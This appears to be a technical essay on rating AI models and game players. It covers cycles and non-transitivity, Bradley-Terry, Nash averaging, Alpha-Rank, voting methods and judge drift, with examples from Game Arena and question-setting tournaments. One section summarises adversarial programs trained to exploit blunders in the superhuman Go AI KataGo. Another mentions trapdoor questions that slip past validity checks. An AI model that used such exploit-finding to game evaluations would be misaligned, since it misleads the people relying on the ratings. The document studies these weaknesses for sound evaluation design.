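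Some games don't narrow at the top. In Colonel Blotto, two players each divide 100 troops among five battlefields without seeing the other's choice, and whoever has more troops on a battlefield wins it. The player with more battlefields wins the game. Tuyls and colleagues analysed choices that people had made in a version on Facebook, and three of the most popular form a cycle when each player assigns the numbers to battlefields at random:

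- 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 always loses to 33, 33, 32, 1, 1, which wins three battlefields narrowly and gives up two.
- 33, 33, 32, 1, 1 loses 90% of the time to 35, 35, 10, 10, 10. The 35s always win, and at least one 10 meets a 1 unless both 1s happen to face the 35s.
- 35, 35, 10, 10, 10 always loses to 20, 20, 20, 20, 20, which wins the three battlefields with 10s.

When Czarnecki and colleagues applied Nash clustering to Blotto, the clusters kept growing towards the top of the skill ranking. Better play means mixing more allocations, because any fixed allocation can be beaten by another.

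### Human records in chess, xiangqi and StarCraft

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) also found the spinning-top shape in games between human players. *JiangJun* (2023) found it in xiangqi, or Chinese chess, using more than 10,000 games from an online platform. That study divided the range of play into bins, tabulated the results between every pair of bins, and measured the cluster size at each Elo level. The clusters were again largest in the middle. However, with 50 bins, for example, 10,000 games would provide only about eight for each of the 1,225 pairs, so luck alone could produce many cycles between bins of similar strength.

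Bertrand and colleagues used far more data and a different method. Their disc model gives each player two numbers, and the fitted model is either transitive or fully cyclic. They fitted it to 4.7 million games between strong players on the chess site Lichess. When they included only pairs that had met more than 80 times, the fit was fully transitive. StarCraft II looked less transitive in 1.7 million tournament games, even when they included only pairs that had met more than 200 times.

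This agrees with the spinning top, since the Lichess players all had ratings above 2200, near the top of the range. But the filter might hide some cycles, because a cycle of three can only show up directly if all three pairs have met more than 80 times, and few groups of online players are likely to have done that. The method also looks at the largest component of the results, so smaller cycles could remain in the rest.

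Even without a clear cycle, a chess rating can depend heavily on the choice of opponents. *CHSM8* (2026) introduces chess-playing language models and rates them in two ways. The simpler rating uses each model's score against one opponent, the chess engine Stockfish limited to a nominal strength of 2000. The other is a Bradley-Terry fit to all 64,746 games, including games between the new models and publicly available ones. If the results were additive, the two ratings would differ only by chance, with a standard error of about 11 Elo points for 1,000 games between equal players. Instead, the new models rise by about 115 points in the full fit, two of them overtake the limited Stockfish, and several models that had done well against Stockfish fall.

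The public models never played one another, so their relative ratings depend entirely on games involving Stockfish and the new models. A different set of those games could change the ratings again.

### An opponent trained to beat KataGo

KataGo is a Go program that plays well above human level. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained programs specifically to beat it in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). These programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo at superhuman settings. They don't play Go well, but they win by leading KataGo into serious blunders it wouldn't normally make.

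The attack also works against other superhuman Go programs without further training, and human experts can learn it and consistently beat those programs without a computer's help. Wang and colleagues found that the main weakness remained even in versions of KataGo trained against the attack.

The attacker beats KataGo but plays Go badly, so an ordinary player who doesn't make KataGo's particular blunders should beat it. That completes a cycle, because KataGo beats the ordinary player.

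Suppose a strong program plays 18 ordinary opponents and one attacker equally often, and scores 95% against each ordinary opponent but 3% against the attacker. The attacker's 97% score against the program corresponds to a lead of about 600 points on the Elo scale, but ratings fitted to the whole pool would not show that lead. The program's average score is 90%, which would still put it first if nobody else did better. The attacker loses to nearly everyone else, so it would finish near the bottom. Bradley-Terry would therefore predict an easy win for the program, even though the program almost always loses to the attacker.

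So a higher Elo rating means a higher expected score against the opponents in the pool, weighted by how often they played. It doesn't imply greater strength against every opponent. KataGo's rating was just as accurate a summary of its games before Wang and colleagues trained their attackers, but none of its opponents in those games had been trained to find this weakness.

The same qualification applies to the spinning top. In a pool of KataGo and weaker ordinary players, KataGo alone would form the first Nash cluster. If one attacker joins, the first cluster becomes a cycle of three. The narrow top that Czarnecki and colleagues observed therefore describes players who were trying to play well in general, or who came from their sampling procedure. Its shape can change when someone searches for a counter to the best player.

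### Ten games and 39 language models

The largest recent tournament of this type is Game Arena, run by Google DeepMind and Kaggle. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* reports 147,015 completed matches between 39 language models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. The matches cover ten games. Five are board games with no hidden information (chess, checkers, Four in a Row, Dots and Boxes, and Lines of Action), and three are two-player games with hidden information (poker, bargaining and Dark Hex). The other two are Word Association and Coin Game, in which each model plays in a team with a copy of itself.

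A single Bradley-Terry fit combines all ten games. Poker had 29,932 matches and chess 8,838, so a plain fit would give poker more influence. The organisers therefore weight each match by one divided by the number of matches in that game, which gives every game the same total weight. The leading models and the last are:

| Place | Model | Rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 424 | 416–432 |
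| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon | 361 | 354–368 |
| 3 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 356 | 349–364 |
| 4 | GPT-6 Astra | 313 | 306–321 |
| 5 | GPT-5.5 | 284 | 277–290 |
| 39 | GPT-6 Luna | 78 | 69–86 |

The top three models have no poker results, so their ratings cover nine games. Gemini 4 Carbon came first in six of those and second in two, but last of 39 models in Dots and Boxes. It used more than twice as many tokens per turn in that game as any other model, so it wasn't reasoning too little.

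The narrow intervals reflect how precisely the matches determine a model's overall rating, not how well that rating predicts results in a particular game. Carbon leads GPT-6 Luna by 346 points overall, which implies an expected score of 88%. But the separate ratings for each game imply expected scores of 99.9% at chess and only 37% at Dots and Boxes.

### Seats

In Dark Hex, two players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. The player who moved first won 61.6% of 2,424 games. That advantage corresponds to about 82 Elo points, more than the gap between first and second place in the combined ratings. If some models moved first more often than others, their ratings would partly reflect that advantage.

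Game Arena deals with seat advantage by mirroring matches. Each pair of models plays a match, then plays again with the seats swapped and the same random seed, so both models get the same starting conditions and the advantage cancels on average. Mirroring doesn't reveal whether a model is unusually good in one seat. Measuring that would require separate ratings for each seat.

Werewolf is a game of deception in which players have secret roles, so a model's raw win rate depends partly on which roles it was given. *Game Arena* (2026), an earlier study from the same project, used about 31,000 games to estimate each model's skill separately as a werewolf, seer, doctor and villager. A question-setting tournament can rate setting and solving separately in much the same way.

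### Equal ratings from opposite strengths

When Game Arena had 23 models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol were almost level, at 247 and 243. Their ratings have since moved to 248 and 222. Here are their direct results, with poker counted as matches of 100 hands:

| Game | Opus 5 wins | Draws | Sol wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Checkers | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Four in a Row | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Dots and Boxes | 28 | 0 | 8 |
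| Lines of Action | 14 | 1 | 3 |
| Chess | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| Dark Hex | 25 | 0 | 15 |
| Coin Game | 7 | 26 | 7 |
| Bargaining | 2 | 12 | 8 |
| Poker | 82 | 0 | 118 |

Across all nine games, Opus won 170 matches and Sol won 169. But Opus won 54 to 13, with one draw, in the first four games, while Sol won every game of chess and 59% of the poker matches. Someone choosing a model for a particular type of problem would learn almost nothing from their near-equal ratings. Some of the difference may come from effort, since Opus used 1.7 to 2.9 times as many reasoning tokens per turn as Sol in the first four games, while Sol used about twice as many as Opus in poker and bargaining.

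Opposite strengths can also produce a cycle when results from several games are combined, even if each game is perfectly transitive. Three of the models provide an example in their separate ratings for three board games:

| Game | o3 | Grok 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 931 | 810 | 622 |
| Four in a Row | 292 | 494 | 428 |
| Checkers | 987 | 548 | 1075 |

The 95% intervals within each row do not overlap. Suppose two models play a long series in each game, and the model that wins more series wins the match. Then o3 should beat Grok by winning at chess and checkers, Grok should beat Opus by winning at chess and Four in a Row, and Opus should beat o3 by winning at Four in a Row and checkers.

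The cycle depends on the scoring. If each model gets its average score over the three games instead, these ratings predict that o3 beats Grok with 61%, Opus beats Grok with 54%, and o3 beats Opus with just over 51%. The order is then o3, Opus, Grok, with no cycle, because Grok's narrow wins against Opus no longer make up for its heavy losses at checkers.

Game Arena's organisers checked whether the overall ranking depends on how they combine the games by trying six alternatives, such as averaging each model's rank across games or giving equal weight to each type of game. Kendall correlations with the published ranking were between 0.916 and 0.946, so between 20 and 31 of the 741 pairs of models changed order. At least four of the top five models stayed in the top five under all six alternatives. The same four models also stayed in the top four places when any one game was left out.

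That is good evidence that the leaders' ranks don't depend on one choice of weights. It doesn't test for cycles, because each of the six alternatives still gives every model one number.

### What Game Arena could miss

*Schedule, Rank, Profile* states that its combined rating assumes a single transitive strength across all the games. One of its simulations shows how much this assumption matters. The simulation removed each model in turn and added it back, generating its new results from the separate ratings for each game. The three top models ended 61 to 71 points below their published ratings. Luck didn't cause these drops, because replacing the random results with their expected values changed the final ratings by at most 2.5 points.

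The difference arose because the simulated scheduler gave the returning models a larger share of games against close opponents than the live tournament had, which pulled their ratings towards the middle. If one strength per model explained all the results, changing the schedule wouldn't move the expected ratings like this. For the top three, the shift is several times the width of the published intervals.

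The schedule could also hide cycles. Playing every pair to the limit would have taken 384,200 matches, so the scheduler saves money by stopping when the order of a pair looks clear. For each pair, it takes the fitted difference in strength d and its estimated variance V, and computes a confidence

q = Φ(|d|/√V)

where Φ converts a number of standard errors into a probability. Up to q = 0.95, the pair keeps its full target of T matches in each seating order. Above that, the target becomes

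T(1 − x³), where x = (q − 0.95)/0.05

About half the target remains at q = 0.99, and none remains at q = 1. Pairs within 40 Elo points of each other used 95.6% of their allowance, while pairs at least 500 points apart used 15.5%.

The fitted rating difference between two models depends on their results against the whole pool. Suppose a weak model has a trick that usually beats one strong model rated 500 points higher. Their few direct games hardly affect the fit, which also includes hundreds of games against others. The fit therefore still gives a high probability that the strong model is better, and the scheduler stops testing the pair, even if the weak model has been winning their games.

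A pair that used 15.5% of a 40-game allowance would play about six games. It would be very surprising if the weak model won at least four of them, since a gap of 500 points predicts this in about one in 9,000 pairs. But someone would notice only by comparing the direct results with the fitted ratings. If the scheduler stopped after two games, the weak model winning both would be much weaker evidence. The chance is about 1 in 350 for each pair, so two such results would be likely among the 711 pairs that met at chess, even without any tricks.

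The scheduler is better suited to detecting the cycles that the spinning top predicts, because those involve models of similar strength, whose pairings get close to the full number of games. It is likely to miss the KataGo type of cycle, in which a generally weak player beats a strong one.

The organisers' checks don't show whether the results contain cycles. Their simulated tournaments draw results from a Bradley-Terry model, which can't produce true cycles. They also replayed the scheduler on a complete chess tournament in which 18 models had played 40 games per pair, and it recovered nearly the same ranking from 24% of the games. But both rankings came from Bradley-Terry fits, so neither could reveal a cycle. The complete tournament would be a good place to look for one, because 40 games per pair would probably be enough to detect a cycle in which each favourite scores 70%.

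### What carries over to question-setting

Evidence from games supports the earlier guess that cycles in *The Token Games* are more likely in the middle of the table than at the top. GPT-5.4 solved nearly every valid puzzle it received, so few opponents had a topic it reliably failed on. A question-setting game should therefore have fewer cycles among its strongest players, as chess does.

The comparison with chess has limits, because the rules of chess fix the problem, while a setter can choose it. A strong chess player eventually learns to handle the common openings, but a setter can move to a new subject whenever solvers master the old one, so the supply of weaknesses may not shrink as models improve. This makes question-setting a little like Blotto, where a player wins by concentrating resources on the right places. Unlike Blotto players, models don't have a fixed total to divide. A new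 model can be better than its predecessor at every subject, and then no choice of topic favors the older model. How far the top narrows therefore depends on whether the best models still have different weak subjects, which can change with each release.

Letting models choose the problems also changes what goes into the rating. Game Arena gives each of its ten games equal weight, so Opus 5 can't replace poker with more Lines of Action. In a question-setting game with a free choice of topic, Opus 5 and Sol could each set only questions that suited them. The rating would then depend on how well a model chooses topics as well as on its skill in them.

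The KataGo attack is the strongest reason to expect non-transitive ratings. Setters in *The Token Games* see the opponent's earlier results, so they can return to a topic that has worked, but they can search very little in seven puzzles. An organisation could instead train a setter against a particular rival for thousands of rounds. If the questions it found were hard for every model, the setter's rating would rise and the order could remain transitive. But if they were hard only for the rival, the setter could beat it even though the rival did better against every other model.

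So far, difficulty in *The Token Games* seems to carry over well between solvers. Henniger and Poesia found that the ranking of setters hardly changed when three models from outside the duels attempted the same puzzles. However, none of the setters had trained against a particular opponent. Agreement among similar solvers also wouldn't prove that a question tests general ability, since KataGo's weakness affected other Go programs too. Including solvers built in different ways would help, as would including skilled people where they can still answer the questions.

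Scoring can also create cycles. A duel in *The Token Games* counts as one win whatever the margin, like a series in the three-game example. Grok's narrow advantages there could outweigh a heavy defeat, which produced a cycle that disappeared when the scores were averaged. Fitting ratings to individual questions would keep the margins and remove some of these cycles, but not those in which the average scores themselves form a cycle.

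Organisers who save money by playing fewer duels should still play a minimum number for every pair, including pairs whose order looks certain. Six duels would usually expose a complete upset, such as a low-rated model that nearly always beats the leader. They would then need to list the pairings whose results differ most from what the fitted ratings predict and replay them with new questions, since some of the largest surprises in any big tournament will be luck.

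## Nash averaging and other ratings that allow for cycles

A Bradley-Terry rating reflects a model's average result against the pool, so adding near-copies of models already in the pool can change it. Such near-copies are common in question-setting tournaments. *The Token Games* and MathDuels, for example, both enter some models twice, at different levels of reasoning effort. Balduzzi and colleagues proposed Nash averaging, whose ratings stay the same however many copies are added. It also allows for cycles, although the models in a cycle usually end up tied.

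### How Nash averaging works

The method starts from the table used to calculate curl, in which L_ij is the log-odds that i beats j. This table is antisymmetric, meaning that L_ji = −L_ij.

Imagine a game between two people. Each secretly picks a model, and if the first picks i and the second picks j, the second pays the first L_ij. (If L_ij is negative, the money goes the other way.) One person's gain is the other's loss, so the game is zero-sum. Either person may also pick at random, choosing model j with probability p_j. Someone who picks model i against this mixture expects to receive

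n_i = Σ_j L_ij p_j

At a Nash equilibrium, neither person can gain by changing their own mixture. Because the game is symmetric, it has an equilibrium in which both people use the same mixture and no model's expected log-odds against it, n_i, is above zero. Some tables have several such equilibria. Nash averaging uses the one with the highest entropy, −Σ p_j ln p_j, which spreads the weight most evenly. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that this highest-entropy equilibrium is unique. Each model's rating is its n_i against that equilibrium's mixture.

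Every model with any weight in the mixture gets a rating of zero. The average of the ratings, weighted by p, is Σ p_i L_ij p_j, which is zero because the L_ij and L_ji terms cancel. No rating is above zero, so if any model with weight were rated below zero, the average would be negative. The models with weight therefore tie for first place, and the rest get zero or less.

Suppose three models form a cycle in which A beats B with log-odds a, B beats C with log-odds b, and C beats A with log-odds c. Nash averaging then weights A, B and C in the ratio b : c : a. A's rating is proportional to ac − ca, which is zero. B's and C's ratings are also zero, so all three tie, however large or unequal a, b and c are.

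### Adding a copy of C

Nash averaging gives each model a third of the weight in the cycle of topic specialists, where each favourite's expected score was 0.70. Nash averaging and Bradley-Terry both rate the three models equal. Suppose someone adds a copy of C that gets the same results as C against A and B and is even with C. If every pair plays equally often, B now meets two opponents it usually beats, and A meets two it usually loses to.

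| Model | Total score | Bradley-Terry rating (Elo points) | Weight in Nash averaging | Nash rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.30 | −35 | 1/3 | 0 |
| B | 1.70 | +35 | 1/3 | 0 |
| C | 1.50 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |
| Copy of C | 1.50 | 0 | 1/6 | 0 |

Bradley-Terry puts B 70 points above A, although no model's play has changed. In Nash averaging, the two copies split C's third of the weight, so the mixture is just as hard for A and B as before.

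Copies can also distort ratings in a pool without cycles. In the pool where K beats M 90% of the time, Bradley-Terry predicted 78%. Lanctot and colleagues calculate that the prediction falls to about 63% with ten copies of L, the middle player.

The guarantee for Nash averaging covers only exact copies, so it doesn't apply when GPT-5.5 at low effort is added alongside GPT-5.5. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang et al., 2026) proves a more useful version for a closely related method. Adding variants of a model doesn't change the weight on any other model if the variants do no better than the original against any opponent. This is because picking the original is never worse than picking a variant. The result wouldn't cover a low-effort version that did better than the original against even one opponent.

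### Setters against solvers

The same idea works for a table with solvers as rows and setters as columns. One person picks a solver, the other picks a setter, and the payoff to the first is that solver's success rate on that setter's questions. The equilibrium now has two mixtures, one of solvers and one of setters. A solver's rating is its success rate on questions from the mixture of setters, and a setter's rating is the failure rate of the mixture of solvers on its questions.

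Here is an invented example:

| Solver | P's questions | Q's questions | R's questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 60% | 1% |
| Y | 50% | 80% | 3% |

With only P and Q as setters, the plain averages are 75% for X and 65% for Y. The equilibrium puts one-third of the weight on P and two-thirds on Q, which gives both solvers a rating of 70%. Adding a copy of P raises X's plain average to 80% but does not change the equilibrium ratings.

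Now a setter R joins, and nearly all of its questions are broken. R's questions are the hardest for both solvers, so the person picking a setter always picks R. The ratings become 1% for X and 3% for Y, which could come from a few lucky guesses, and the questions from P and Q no longer affect them. Plain averaging is much less sensitive to R's questions and still puts X ahead, 50% to 44%. Organisers therefore have to remove invalid questions before they build the table.

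A validity check may not be enough, because trapdoor questions can pass it. In *The Token Games*, GPT-5.4's valid puzzles stumped opponents 64% of the time, while those from GPT-5.5, the next hardest, did so 42% of the time. If GPT-5.4's puzzles were the hardest for every solver, Nash averaging would give them all the weight, and the solver ratings would measure only success on one model's puzzles, many of which involve hashing.

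### The Atari result

Balduzzi and colleagues applied this form of the method to 20 agents on 54 Atari games, with scores on each game rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The agents included learning programs, a program that acted at random, and a human player. Nash averaging put the human in a tie for first place with the best programs, which plain averages had suggested were better than the human. Balduzzi and colleagues concluded that the collection had too many games that suited programs and too few that tested specifically human skills.

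That finding applied to the programs of 2018. Two years later, DeepMind's Agent57 beat the standard human benchmark on all 57 games in a slightly larger collection.

### Objections to Nash averaging

If one model beats all the others, Nash averaging gives it all the weight, so the other models' ratings depend only on their results against it. In the introduction's transitive pool, A beats B 80% of the time and C 60%, while B beats C 55%. Nash averaging puts C about 170 Elo points above B, a much bigger mistake than Bradley-Terry's 24 points. Bradley-Terry would give the same 170-point gap if B and C had played only A.

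This is less of a problem for someone who wants only the best model. Nash averaging always puts a model first if it beats every other model, but Bradley-Terry doesn't always do so. In the pool where L dominates M, Bradley-Terry put L first even though K beat both L and M.

Lanctot and colleagues object to Nash averaging because a few tasks can determine the ratings. They ran it on eight learning programs and the same 54 Atari games. Four programs tied for first, and only four games had any weight. When they added a human and a random player, the human replaced one of the programs in the tie, and the weight moved to a different set of four games, with only Breakout in common. They also tried AgentBench, which tests language models as agents in eight environments. Web shopping got 86.5% of the weight and a household task got the rest. GPT-4 came first in every environment except web shopping,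 so it only tied with GPT-3.5 Turbo.

A rating that ignores 50 of 54 games is hard to defend as a summary of what the models can do. It could be defended as a worst-case rating, since someone who doesn't know which tasks a model will face may want to know how it does on the least favourable mix. But Balduzzi and colleagues themselves call Nash "a harsh master", and add that an evaluator may have good reason to disagree with its choice of tasks.

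A single unusual opponent can have a similar effect. KataGo, ordinary Go players and the program trained to attack KataGo form a cycle, so Nash averaging would rate them all equal, which hides how much better KataGo is than ordinary players. Bradley-Terry ratings instead hide the attacker's success against KataGo.

The equilibrium can also change sharply when the results barely change. Suppose A beats B 82% of the time and B beats C 82% of the time. If C wins 50.1% of its games against A, the three form a cycle and all get the same rating. If A wins 50.1% instead, the equilibrium puts all its weight on A, and B is rated about 260 points below A. C is rated less than one point below A, despite losing to B 82% of the time. With six duels per pair, as in *The Token Games*, chance could easily determine which of these two outcomes appears.

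Balduzzi and colleagues do prove a weaker form of stability. If every entry in the table is within ε of its true value, no model can beat the resulting mixture by more than ε in true log-odds. This holds even when the ratings calculated from the mixture are badly wrong.

Finally, organisers can't give a topic more importance by including more tasks about it. This follows from ignoring copies, and Lanctot and colleagues count it as a defect. It seems less serious in a question-setting game, where the number of questions on a topic often reflects the setters' habits, such as Gemini 3 Flash's concentration on bit manipulation, rather than an organiser's decision. Organisers who consider some topics more important can fix the mix of topics and average the results within each one.

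### Alpha-Rank

Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, rate agents by how long an evolving population would spend using each one. In the simplest version, all m members of the population use the same agent until one of them switches to another. If the new agent has an advantage Δ over the old one, it takes over the population with probability

(1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

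The number α controls how strongly evolution favours better agents. When α is large, the probability that a new agent replaces the old one is close to 1 if the new agent usually wins against it, and close to 0 if it usually loses. The population keeps moving to agents that beat the current one, and an agent's rating is the fraction of time the population spends on it in the long run.

In the three-model cycle, the population spends a third of its time on each model. With a copy of C in the pool, it spends 20% on A, 40% on B, and 20% each on C and its copy. Two agents can take over from A instead of one, so the population leaves A twice as fast. Alpha-Rank therefore handles cycles but not copies, and it favours B for much the same reason as Bradley-Terry does.

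With a large α, a 51% favourite counts as much as a 99% favourite. The method's main advantage is that it also works for games that have many players or aren't zero-sum, where finding a Nash equilibrium is often impractical. Omidshafiei and colleagues tried it on versions of AlphaGo and AlphaZero, simulated soccer and poker. For the cycle of Zen and two weaker AlphaGo versions, the method would give each program a third of the time, whereas Elo put the policy-network version first. In the full pool, the complete AlphaGo beat every other program, so it would get all the time.

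The method needs a lot of data, because one mistake about which agent beats which can change how the population evolves. In *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information*, Rowland, Omidshafiei and colleagues (2019) calculate how many games guarantee the correct result with a chosen probability, based on the smallest gap between two agents' scores against the same opponent. For 18 models and a smallest gap of five percentage points, their formula requires about 8,100 games per ordered pairing for 95% confidence. Fewer games would often be enough, since this is a worst-case guarantee, but *The Token Games* has only three. Rowland and colleagues also show how to calculate an interval for each agent's rating from the uncertainty in the results, which would be useful in a small tournament.

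### Voting methods

Lanctot and colleagues treat each task as a voter that ranks the agents. In a question-setting game, each setter could be a voter that ranks the solvers by how many of its questions they answered. Because only the rankings matter, the scores don't need a common scale. The lack of a common scale was a problem for Nash averaging on Atari, where the raw scores for one game, Skiing, were so negative that it would have received all the weight.

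Lanctot and colleagues favour a voting method called the maximal lottery. It uses the same two-person game as Nash averaging, but the payoff for choosing x against y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. A setter whose questions nobody solves has no preference between models, so it has no effect. If models answer a few of its questions correctly by luck, it still has only one vote.

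Lanctot and colleagues get a full ranking by removing the winners and repeating the process with the remaining agents. In the introduction's transitive pool, A wins the first round and B beats C in the second, which gives the correct order of A, B, C. Nash averaging and Bradley-Terry both put C above B.

Voting has the disadvantage of ignoring margins. If each game has one vote, the Game Arena ratings of o3, Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 at three board games again produce a cycle. The maximal lottery gives each model a probability of one third, even though averaging the expected scores produced a clear order.

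On Atari, all nine voting methods that Lanctot and colleagues tried ranked Rainbow first among the eight programs. Adding the human and the random player hardly changed the order of the original programs, so the results were more stable than those of Nash averaging. They also tested predictions on about 31,000 games of Diplomacy, a seven-player negotiation game. Some voting methods predicted the order of finish in new games better than Elo, and others did no better or worse. That comparison didn't include the maximal lottery, their preferred method, so it doesn't show that the maximal lottery predicts well.

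Maximal lotteries are unaffected by copies of agents, but copies of voters can change them. Ten setters with the same speciality get ten votes, which suits organisers who want to give a speciality more weight by repeating it. Liu, Gemp and colleagues (2025) argue in *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a platform where anyone can submit prompts needs protection against copies of prompts as well as copies of models.

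Even protection against copies of agents may be less useful when results are scarce. *Ranked Pairs*, another voting method, keeps the same winner when copies join an election with complete votes. In simulations that collected results gradually, *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) added eight near-copies to eight agents, and ranking errors generally increased. Some of that increase could come from having twice as many agents to rank.

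### What happens when developers chase a rating

Liu and colleagues simulated what could happen if developers tried only to maximise their Elo ratings. Each model had a level of ability in each of several unrelated skills, and each prompt tested some mix of them. At every step, the simulation added an improved model that would rank first in the pool. In one version the prompts stayed the same, while in another each step also added whichever of 64 candidate prompts separated the models most.

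Over 32 trials, rating models by Elo led them to specialise. Suppose 60% of the average prompt tests ciphers and 40% tests algebra. A unit of improvement in ciphers then adds 0.6 to a model's average advantage, while a unit in algebra adds 0.4, so a developer trying to raise the rating always chooses ciphers. Adding prompts that separated the models made this worse, because the models already differed most in the popular skill and prompts about that skill separated them best.

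This simulation is a reason for caution about games like SepaRank, which reward setters for spreading solvers' answers apart, because setters could keep returning to the subject on which the current models differ most. It is only a simulation, though, and real developers have other goals.

Liu and colleagues instead propose a three-player game in which one player picks a prompt and the other two, the "king" and the "rebel", each pick a model. The king's payoff is how much better its model's answer is than the rebel's, from −1 to 1. The rebel's payoff is the negative of the king's, except that it is always −1 if both pick the same model. The prompt player's payoff is the absolute difference in quality between the two answers. A model's rating is how much the king's payoff would change by switching from its equilibrium strategy to that model, which is at most zero.

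In the simulation, these ratings encouraged improvement across different skills. Once the best models are equally good at ciphers, cipher prompts no longer separate them, and the weight moves to another skill. The payoffs also remove the incentive to ask impossible questions, because a question that every model fails doesn't separate them. But a question that only one model can answer from memory would separate the models well, even if it tested nothing useful.

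A game like this can have many equilibria. Liu and colleagues choose among them using a measure of entropy that counts copies as one option. With ordinary entropy, copied prompts changed the ratings. Nash averaging uses ordinary entropy without this problem in the two-player game.

Liu and colleagues tested the method on 500 prompts and 17 language models. The initial rankings were close to Elo's, with a few models moving by a place or two. They then added up to 500 redundant prompts on which Gemini 1.5 Pro did badly. Gemini stayed first in the equilibrium ratings, but with 250 extra prompts it had already dropped well down the Elo ranking. This is good evidence that the method resists repeated prompts, but poor evidence that Gemini was the best model, because Gemini 1.5 Pro was also the judge. A small share of the prompts had most of the influence, so the method still has one of Nash averaging's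 weaknesses.

### Deviation ratings

Marris, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Deviation Ratings*, avoid having to choose one equilibrium. They use coarse correlated equilibria, in which an imaginary mediator draws a combination of choices for all the players from a distribution σ. No player can expect to gain by ignoring the mediator and committing to one fixed choice. For player p, the gain from always making choice a′ is

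δ_p(a′) = Σ σ(a) [G_p(a′, a_−p) − G_p(a)]

Here a is the combination that the mediator draws, a_−p is the other players' part of it, and G_p is player p's payoff. The algorithm first finds a σ that minimizes the largest of these gains. The choices that still have that gain receive it as their rating. The algorithm then holds those ratings fixed and repeats the process for the remaining choices. Several different σ may give the same gains, but the ratings are unique.

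These ratings stay the same if you add copies of models or tasks, a mixture of existing choices, or a bonus that depends only on what the other players choose. A model that is at least as good as another in every situation never gets a lower rating. In two-player zero-sum games, the method gives the same ratings as Nash averaging, apart from a constant.

Marris and colleagues applied it to LiveBench, a benchmark with 18 tasks. Two players each chose a model and a third chose a task, and the third player's payoff was the gap between the two models' scores. Four models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 1.5 Pro) tied for first, whereas Elo and plain averages separated them. The four had different strengths, such as code generation for Claude and summarising for Gemini. The tie describes those differences fairly, but a reader choosing between the four still has to look at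 the separate tasks.

### Newer methods from 2026

Khalaf and colleagues found that maximal lotteries can depend heavily on who votes. On data from LMArena, the successor to Chatbot Arena, the lottery put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. But preferences varied by language, and for the five most disputed pairs of models, two groups of voters disagreed about which model was better 42% to 47% of the time.

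Their "robust lottery" is the mixture of models with the best guaranteed result when the proportions of the groups can change. Allowing any proportions across four language groups produced four winners instead of one: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4. On votes held back for testing, this improved results for the worst group and slightly reduced them for the groups that had done best. For question-setting, the groups could be topics or setters. The organisers have to choose the groups, and the method gives a set of winners instead of a full ranking.

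*Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (Ma, Feuerriegel and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate equilibrium for each prompt. Its method, NashEval, adds a penalty for concentrating the weight on a few models, which makes the equilibrium unique and stops it from jumping after a small change in the results. However, the penalty also removes the protection against copies. With a standard squared penalty, three equally good models each get a third of the weight. If a copy of one is added, all four get a quarter, so that model and its copy together get half.

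Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, with preferences from three judges. They measured exploitability, the average margin by which the strongest opponent would beat the mixture of models chosen for each prompt. NashEval scored 0.380, against 0.395 for a Bradley-Terry model that also adjusted to the prompt and 0.423 for a single maximal lottery. The improvement over Bradley-Terry is small. Ma and colleagues write that NashEval beat every competitor, but in their reported head-to-head results a simpler Bradley-Terry version beat it by 0.014. Allowing the ratings to vary by prompt may have helped more than allowing for cycles.

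Any table of pairwise results leaves out some information. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (2026) gives an example with six models and two populations of voters whose preferences differ but produce identical pairwise results. Bradley-Terry ranks the models the same way for both populations. Nash averaging and maximal lotteries couldn't distinguish the populations either, because they use the same table. Organisers of a question-setting tournament can avoid this loss by keeping the results for each question.

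MathDuels is well suited to these methods because its solvers attempt nearly all the same problems. *The Token Games* could also provide a table of solve rates, but each rate would come from at most 42 puzzles and could have a standard error of about eight percentage points. Resampling the duels and recalculating the equilibrium each time would show how often each model had any weight. A model with weight in only half of the resamples would have a weak claim to joint first place.

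## How ratings drift when judges, opponents or test software change

A model's rating can change between tournaments even if its weights, and therefore its ability, stay the same. The organisers may have changed the judge, the pool of opponents, the anchor (the model or group whose rating they hold fixed) or the harness (the prompts, parsers and software through which a model plays). Resampling one tournament's results shows how far luck could have moved a rating, but it can't show the effect of these changes.

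### Strict and lenient judges

In the Rasch model, the log-odds of a right answer equal the solver's ability minus the question's difficulty. When a judge marks the answers, the formula needs a third term, the judge's severity c_j:

log-odds that judge j accepts m's answer to p = a_m − d_p − c_j

A judge who is more lenient by 0.3 raises every solver's log-odds of having an answer accepted by 0.3, or about 52 Elo points. A solver that had 60% of its answers accepted would then have 67% accepted.

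If every answer has the same judge, severity cancels when we compare two solvers. The trouble comes when the judge changes just as a new model arrives. Suppose judge 1 marked the old models' answers to a stored set of questions, and judge 2 marks a newcomer's answers to the same questions. The two sets of marks depend on

a_old − d_p − c_1 and a_new − d_p − c_2

The newcomer's ability appears only in the combination a_new − c_2. If judge 2 is 0.3 more lenient, the marks are the same as if the newcomer were 0.3 more able, and more answers from the newcomer won't separate the two explanations. But if judge 2 also marks the old models' stored answers, the abilities and difficulties are unchanged, so the change in the marks gives c_1 − c_2.

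The error reverses when the newcomer sets questions. The lenient judge also grades old models' answers to these questions, so the questions seem 0.3 easier than they are. The newcomer's solver rating is 52 points too high and its setter rating 52 points too low. The errors cancel in an equally weighted composite, so the composite could look stable even though the judge has changed.

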